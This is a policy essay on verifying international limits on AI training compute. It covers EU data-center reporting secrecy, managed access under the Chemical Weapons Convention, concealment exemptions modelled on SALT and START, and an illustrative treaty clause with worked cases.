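The EU collects information about individual data centers that would be useful to an AI inspector, but keeps nearly all of it secret. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Operators must report information about each site every year, including its owner, municipality, floor area, computing capacity, and energy and water use. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

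Article 5(5) requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. It also classifies the figures in advance as commercially sensitive, so officials have little reason to weigh document requests on their merits. The EU would probably have to amend this provision before it could give the figures to a foreign government or an AI agency.

In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the provision to Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission's draft of December 2023 provided for publishing the data in aggregate. In January 2024 both organizations proposed adding the same confidentiality clause, and the final text followed it almost word for word. The Commission did not accept DIGITALEUROPE's (2024) proposal that officials erase the data within two years. The Commission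 told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its plan, and it rejected the accusation of copying, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

In arguing for secrecy, DIGITALEUROPE said that a competitor who knew the number of racks at a site could work out what hardware a cloud company used and which services it sold, especially by combining that number with other figures. It also said that attackers could use data on electricity and traffic to pick important targets, and that operators that rent space to other companies would need figures from their tenants, whose contracts might forbid sharing them. The regulation addresses this last concern by letting such operators collect the figures anonymously.

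These reasons are fairly good for racks and data traffic but weaker for a site's annual electricity use. Epoch AI can already estimate the power capacity of many large sites from their fans and permits, and a competitor or an attacker could do the same.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. Thirty-five members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The critics' objection is strongest against the clause's breadth, because it treats a water bill the same way as a server inventory.

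People close to the Commission defended the secrecy to Schmidt and Joyner by saying that operators might stop reporting if the EU published their figures. But most had not reported even when their figures were kept secret. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counted 770 reports for the first period, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199 data centers. In Ireland, a major center of the industry, 18 of an estimated 123 reported. Germany, which has its own reporting law, had the highest rate, at 73 percent.

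The real compliance rate is uncertain, because the estimate of 2,199 may include sites too small to have to report, and only 608 of the 770 reports were for sites above the reporting threshold. Publishing the data might have reduced reporting further. Still, a promise of confidentiality was not enough to make companies report. Uptime Institute found that many operators withheld some or all of the required data because they considered it business confidential, even though the regulation protected it from publication.

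The Commission is now making a small part of the record public. Its draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) would keep the secrecy clause but exempt from it whatever appears on a new public label for each site. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that the label will grade energy and water efficiency from A to G, with the first labels due by August 15, 2027. The Commission approved the scheme on September 21, 2026, subject to two months in which the European Parliament and member governments could object. An efficiency grade would be of little use to an AI inspector, because small and huge sites can earn the same grade.

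The March draft would also waive reporting for data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection. This exemption is harder to abuse than the Soviet transfer of tanks to coastal defense, because an operator would have to move its other customers out to qualify.

### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles trade secrets through managed access instead of exempting them from inspection. The host may shield unrelated secrets but must still help inspectors check compliance. The detailed rules for managed access apply to challenge inspections, which any member can request at a site in another member's territory.

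The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn what else is in it. In a sensitive complex, it can ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

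In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of resolving the concern. It may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation. The Soviet side never had a comparable procedure for the Minuteman shelters. It could complain about the covers but could not ask the crews to lift a corner.

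Inspectors and hosts negotiate access on the spot. Inspectors cannot force entry, but their report describes how much access and cooperation they got. The convention's 41-member Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The members can take serious cases to the United Nations. A separate commission handles disputes over leaks of confidential information from the inspecting organization.

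In theory, this arrangement is better than an exemption, but no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, so nobody knows how well it would work against a member determined to cheat. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but under less demanding rules. The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right.

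### The drug industry's objection

American chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification. The American drug industry took a very different position on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's main lobby group, opposed routine visits. Its members worried that inspectors could learn how they grew their production microbes or carry some away. An inspection could also damage a company's reputation even if inspectors found nothing. PhRMA was more open to inspections based on specific evidence, provided governments voted to approve each one and the company controlled what inspectors saw.

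The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on July 25, 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making compliance easier to verify. It is hard to tell how much the drug industry's opposition mattered, because American officials also wanted to protect biodefense work and export controls. British trial inspections in the 1990s had suggested that managed access could protect commercial secrets at drug plants, but they did not persuade PhRMA, the industry's American trade group.

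AI developers have a similar worry, and at least as much reason for it. A chemical sample reveals the chemical's composition but not necessarily how to make it, whereas a few living cells can be enough to reproduce a company's production strain. Model weights are even easier to copy. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors should therefore never handle the weights, even under a promise of confidentiality.

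### Inspecting one cloud customer

Suppose the tenant with 10,000 chips is a French drug company using an American cloud. It says that it is screening molecules with a finished model and training nothing. The agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, and a foreign government asks for an inspection. Under managed access, the inspectors might get the following:

| Subject | Disclosed to inspectors | Withheld |
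|---|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent code for the tenant, the same at every provider | The company's name, unless the check fails |
| Amount of use | 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours | Prices and contract terms |
| Location | The tenant's racks, chip serial numbers and cables | Other tenants' equipment, under covers |
| Type of work | Power readings from chips that inspectors choose | Code, molecules and results |
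| Model | A digital fingerprint that changes if the declared model does | The weights |
| Accuracy of the declaration | A yes or no after rerunning samples on machines that both governments trust | The data used in the rerun |

The inspectors could probe a random sample of the 10,000 chips instead of all of them. On the earlier assumptions, a training run on about 320 chips could reach the limit in 90 days. If the tenant had hidden such a run, a sample of 100 chips would include at least one of the 320 about 96 percent of the time. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested was right 97 percent of the time, so a sample of 100 chips with no hidden training might produce about three false alarms. The inspectors would have to record any flagged chips for longer before accusing anyone.

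Advance notice of an inspection is a bigger problem at a data center than at a chemical plant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Cleaning a reactor in that time may leave traces, but a tenant can stop a training run in seconds. The provider would therefore have to keep sealed usage and power records from the first day of the rental, and probably install some probes in advance.

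The provider could also lie about which chips were idle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor does not learn what that work is. This check would help with the other chips in the building but not with the drug company's, which everyone agrees are busy.

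The tenant's code number would probably cause the most argument. Inspectors need the code to add up one customer's use across several clouds, but someone has to match codes to names. If the American government does so, a rival may suspect it of giving a favored company two codes. If an international agency does so, a drug company has to trust the agency's staff not to tell competitors which of its projects need so much computing.

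The company might also refuse to let anyone rerun its work. The American government would then have to offer another check, such as interviews with the company's engineers or a longer period of power readings. If it offered nothing adequate, the other parties would need a rule for what to conclude. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. To avoid this, providers could require customers to consent to these checks in every contract for a large number of chips.

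## Ways to draft an exemption for AI

Providers can write consent to inspections into their contracts only if they know which secrets the agreement lets them keep. Drafters have four main options. They could ban concealment with no exemption, as the two MIRI drafts do. They could exempt current practices in general, as SALT I did, or exempt only a closed list of named practices. Or they could write a conditional exemption, which permits a named practice only if the party using it gives the others another way to check, as START I did for the roofs over mobile missiles.

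### Four designs

| Design | Who gains | Cost to ordinary cloud users | Likely abuse | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Governments with strong intelligence agencies | Doubt about whether encryption is lawful | Accusing a rival's clouds of concealment over ordinary security | The same security in the accuser's own clouds |
| Open exemption | States and companies that were already secretive | Little at first; no protection for later improvements | Passing off a new practice as an old one | Old satellite images, invoices, audits and contracts |
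| Closed list | Companies whose practices are on the list | Little for listed protections; delay for new ones | Hiding banned work behind a listed practice | Building plans, suppliers' records, staff reports |
| Conditional exemption | Other governments, and companies that can afford the checks | Slightly higher prices, mainly for large users | Stopping work before a check, or falsifying records | Mismatches between power, usage and billing records |

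Leaving out the exemption helps governments that are good at breaking into networks, because their targets would have no clause to cite. It does not make cheating much harder, because evidence of a company's motive for encrypting data would probably have to come from staff. The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report concealed chips or false declarations, and requires parties to offer them asylum or similar protection. A frivolous accusation would be easier to expose, because cloud companies advertise their encryption and anyone can check the catalogs of the accuser's own providers.

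Under an open exemption, a bank could keep the encryption it had when the agreement was signed, but it would face difficulty later when its provider wanted to add a protection that nobody had used before. Other governments would need records from before the baseline to catch a party passing off a new practice as an old one. Archived satellite images would be enough to check whether a roof predated the baseline, but the company under suspicion would hold most of the evidence about security and contracts.

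A closed list lets a provider look up what it may do. The obvious abuse is to hide banned work behind something on the list, such as by keeping undeclared chips in a windowless storage room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that a nuclear facility matches its declared design. The same check could reveal hidden rooms in a data center. Records from the companies that supply specialized data-center components could also help.

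START I itself contains a short closed list that uses the word "current". The treaty bans longer-range ballistic missiles on ships other than submarines, but it does not require changes to "current ballistic missile storage, transport, loading, or unloading practices". According to the American analysis that FAS reprints, this let the United States keep moving submarine missiles on specially configured ships. "Current" was less risky here than in 1972 because the exemption covers only four activities, all involving ballistic missiles, and does not concern concealment.

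START I's rules on telemetry are a closer model for a conditional exemption in computing than its rules on roofs, because they dealt with encryption. Each side had to broadcast all the measurements a missile made during a test flight and hand over recordings afterward. However, on up to eleven flights a year, each side could encrypt data from the missile's front section only, which carries the warheads, or record that data on board for later recovery. A flight that used both methods counted as two.

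START I's division of missile data is a more useful precedent for AI than its quota of encrypted flights. The treaty sometimes let a country keep data from a missile's front section secret, but data from the rest of the missile always had to be readable. A cloud provider could likewise keep a customer's code and data secret while reporting the customer's chip-hours and power use. A quota of encrypted jobs would not work because a single hidden training run could produce a banned model. The missile quota was safer, since eleven partly encrypted flights could not hide a whole missile program.

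Conditions cost money, but there is precedent for monitoring private industry on this scale. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and that the US nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Belfield recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would spare most cloud customers. He also notes that the IAEA got its model inspection agreement thirteen years after its founding, so drafters should not assume that inspectors will be ready on the first day.

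Stopping work just before a check is the hardest abuse to prevent. While a government prepares to open a suspected site, the *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Officials might catch someone removing chips, but only sealed records would reveal a deleted training run.

The best agreement would probably mix these designs. A closed list can exempt guards and fences without conditions, because they hide nothing that other governments have to check. A cover over cooling equipment, or a secret contract with a very large customer, should be exempt only under certain conditions. An open exemption is the worst choice for AI, because every dispute would depend on old, privately held records.

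### Dates, inventories and limits

Drafters need a baseline date only for things they want to exempt because they already exist. The date should fall before governments announce the talks. If governments announced talks in March 2027, signed in December 2028, and used the signing date as the baseline, companies would have 21 months to put up covers and then call them existing. SALT II exempted certain airplanes only if a party had used them to test cruise missiles before March 7, 1979, about three months before signature. Parties then had six months after the treaty took effect to make those airplanes look different from others of their type or stop using them for tests. A company that built a cover in good faith after the baseline should get a similar grace period.

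A declared inventory would put the baseline in writing. Each party would list its existing covers and the sites where it uses them, and anything missing from the list would have no protection. This rule would have forced the Soviet Union to take a position on Kamchatka in 1972. START I shows how to check an inventory. The parties exchanged data within 30 days of the treaty's taking effect, inspected the listed sites between day 45 and day 165, and updated the data every six months. They could publish most of the data but kept coordinates and site diagrams from the public. An AI inventory should be much shorter than a full account of a company's security, because a list of every lock and password rule would help attackers more than inspectors.

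Limits on size, number and duration work only if drafters specify what to measure. The SALT I limit on silo growth, summarized in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, left open which dimensions counted. For covers at a data center, a sensible limit would cap both the total area covered at one time and the number of days per year that covers are used. If the limits applied to each cover separately, a crew could put several small covers side by side, or take a cover down for an afternoon and put it back up. A vaguer standard, such as the "normal construction schedule" in the Ford Library's 1975 draft of SALT II, would be of little use in an industry growing this quickly.

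### New sites and the test of purpose

Whether new sites inherit protection should depend on the practice. A new data center should be able to use the same encryption and guards as an old one, or the agreement would put newer companies at a disadvantage. Covers should be treated differently because each new one hides more. START I made a similar distinction for missiles on static display. The parties listed and exempted those already on display at signature, but could add no more than 20 afterward. An AI agreement could let new sites use covers once the party had declared the site, under the same limits that apply to other sites.

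Drafters also have to choose between a test of purpose and a test of effect. SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's text, used purpose for its general ban and effect for silo shelters. Effect is the better test for a physical cover because satellite images don't show why it was put up. But to argue that a cover impedes a foreign satellite, the accuser has to discuss what its satellites can see. Drafters could avoid this by listing features that must stay visible from above, such as fans, generators and substations. Purpose could still matter when governments decide what to do about a breach, since a careless contractor deserves a milder response than a secret training program.

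### Proof, review and disputes

The government that relies on the exemption should bear the burden of proof, because its companies have the plans and meter readings that can show a practice is on the list and within its limits. The accuser should only have to identify the site and give a reason for suspicion. Nobody should have to prove that nothing happened under a cover. American crews could never have proved that for the Minuteman silos. If the records are inadequate, the government should either offer another check, as managed access requires, or end the practice.

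START I was to last 15 years, with possible extensions of five years at a time, and the parties had to meet at least a year before it expired to discuss extending it. Fifteen years is too long for rules about computing, and three would be more reasonable. But if the whole exemption expired automatically, a government could threaten to let the protection for encryption lapse to win a concession on something else. To prevent this, permission for encryption could continue until the parties agreed to change it, and only the permission for covers would expire unless renewed. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body revise the definitions of restricted AI research, and a similar body could adjust the limits on covers without a new treaty.

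The body that hears disputes needs privacy, but not as much as the SCC had. In March 1978 the Soviet side objected that the United States had published a paper on compliance the month before. Both American commissioners told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had made the SCC's discussions more useful, and Graybeal added that governments should reconsider afterward whether to publish the results. An AI agreement could require a panel of engineers to hear both sides in private and publish a finding of fact within a fixed time. Governments would then decide on the consequences. Neither the accuser nor the accused should be able to veto the finding. The United States and China might well insist on a veto, and the panel's published reasons would then be more useful than its vote.

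### An illustrative clause

The following clause is only an illustration, and its numbers are examples.

> 1. The ban on concealment applies to any measure that impedes verification, whatever its purpose, except as paragraph 2 provides.
> 2. The ban does not apply to:
>    (a) covers over outdoor equipment at a declared site during construction or repair, up to 1,000 square meters at one time and 60 days in any year;
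>    (b) encryption and isolation of customers' data, of any strength; or
>    (c) contracts that keep customers' names and work from the public.
> 3. A party using a cover shall remove it within 12 hours of a request and leave it off for at least six hours.
> 4. Providers shall keep sealed records of the chip-hours and power used by each customer that uses more than 100,000 AI chip-hours in a year, and shall open them to inspectors on request. No contract or encryption may prevent this.
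> 5. A party relying on paragraph 2 shall show within 14 days of a complaint that it meets the conditions. Otherwise it shall end the practice or give inspectors another way to check.
> 6. A cover that stood on the baseline date and is listed in the inventory may exceed the limits for one year. Paragraph 2(a) expires after three years unless the parties renew it.

At $2 per chip-hour, the threshold in paragraph 4 is $200,000 a year, or about 11 chips running constantly. Most cloud customers would never reach it. A training run of 10²⁴ operations on the chips in the earlier example, at 40 percent of their capacity, would take about 694,000 chip-hours, well over the threshold.

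Suppose first that a crew replacing chillers in winter covers 2,500 square meters of a cooling yard for 45 days. Its previous covers were never larger than 900 square meters. The new cover exceeds the limit, so the exemption does not apply, and nobody has to decide whether a bigger cover is still the same practice. The crew's government has 14 days to have the cover made smaller or arrange another check. Snow does not excuse the larger cover, although the other side might take it into account and accept photographs taken underneath.

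The clause works less well for covers within the limit. At the Google site in Omaha, the openings of all 14 cooling fans total only about 330 square meters, so a lawful cover might hide most of the cooling at a very large site for two months. A request to remove the cover would solve that. But if the crew had used the time to dig a basement for undeclared chips, removing the cover would reveal only a finished floor. To detect the basement, inspectors would have to compare the building with its plans before the crew closed it up.

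In the second case, a cloud company adopts stronger encryption two years after signature, and all its AI chips now encrypt data while using it. Paragraph 2(b) permits this at old and new sites alike, and the company does not have to show that anyone used the technology before signature. A foreign agency that had been reading the company's traffic would lose its access and have no grounds for complaint. Some governments would find that hard to accept, but it follows from letting hospitals and banks improve their security.

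The answer is less clear if the new system also hides how the chips are behaving. For example, it might send dummy data between them so that the traffic always looks the same. That would remove a useful sign of training, and it is unclear whether "encryption and isolation" in the clause includes dummy traffic. Paragraph 4 protects only records of chip-hours and power, which are not enough to identify training. A better clause would list every reading that must remain available after an upgrade, including the volume of traffic between chips, and require the provider to install a replacement before switching one off.

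The third case is a new contract in which a provider promises a drug company never to reveal the company's name, its work or the size of its bill to anyone. The company may keep all this from the public and its competitors. But if the company passes the threshold, the provider must show inspectors the usage records despite the contract. A customer that signs a contract after the agreement gets the same secrecy as one that signed before it.

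The clause does not define a customer. A company could open seven accounts through resellers, keep each just under 100,000 chip-hours, and together have enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations. Shared customer codes would help only if someone found out who owned the accounts.

The clause also makes no exception for classified work, and governments would almost certainly ask for one. If they got it, a banned run could move to a military data center. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, partly because inspections could expose unrelated secrets. This separation would make a narrow exception easier to police, but armies already have their own data centers.

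### Objections to the list and the date

Hospitals probably don't need an exemption, because the word "deliberate" in the MIRI drafts already protects ordinary security and no sensible government would accuse a hospital of hiding a training run. A large cloud company in a rival country has more need of one, because its encryption is certainly deliberate and might be hiding something. An accusation could also do damage before anyone resolved it, since the MIRI drafts allow for sanctions. Drafters who dislike exemptions could more simply leave cyber operations out of the definition of national technical means. Encryption would then need much less protection. Spies would still break into networks, but nobody could call fixing a software flaw a treaty violation.

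Graybeal's warning that precise terms invite evasion and expose intelligence sources applies to a list of exemptions too. If covers under 1,000 square meters are exempt, crews will put up covers of 999. That does little harm if drafters choose the limit with this in mind and keep the general ban for everything not on the list. For buildings, exposing sources is a smaller worry than in 1979, because private analysts have published their methods for counting fans. The risk is greater for signals and cyber collection. A rival that saw a list of network readings that providers must leave exposed would learn which ones foreign agencies find useful. It would be safer to have providers report those readings openly to inspectors, because the list would then show what the agreement needs and not what an agency can already intercept.

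Security specialists have good reason to dislike a fixed baseline, because attackers would keep improving after the parties signed, while defenders would have to justify every change. The illustrative clause avoids most of this problem by applying the baseline only to covers, but it cannot list protections that nobody has invented yet. The parties could let a provider adopt a new protection as soon as it notified them, subject to a review within 90 days. That would be reckless if the protection also blocked the usage records, since the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a banned run in less than three days. Providers would therefore have to show that the records still worked before switching on the new protection.

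The hardest objection to answer is that an exemption for existing practice rewards secretive countries. Graybeal told the senators that secrecy was "a national asset to the Soviets", who expected something in return for giving any of it up. An open exemption would let such a state keep its secrecy without conceding anything, while a country with public permits and a free press had little secrecy to preserve. A common list would formally remove that advantage by allowing every country the same covers and contracts. But a government that can silence local newspapers and withhold building permits from the public would still have an advantage, because neither counts as concealment from a satellite. Open countries would need inspections to make up for this, and should bargain for them before agreeing to the list.
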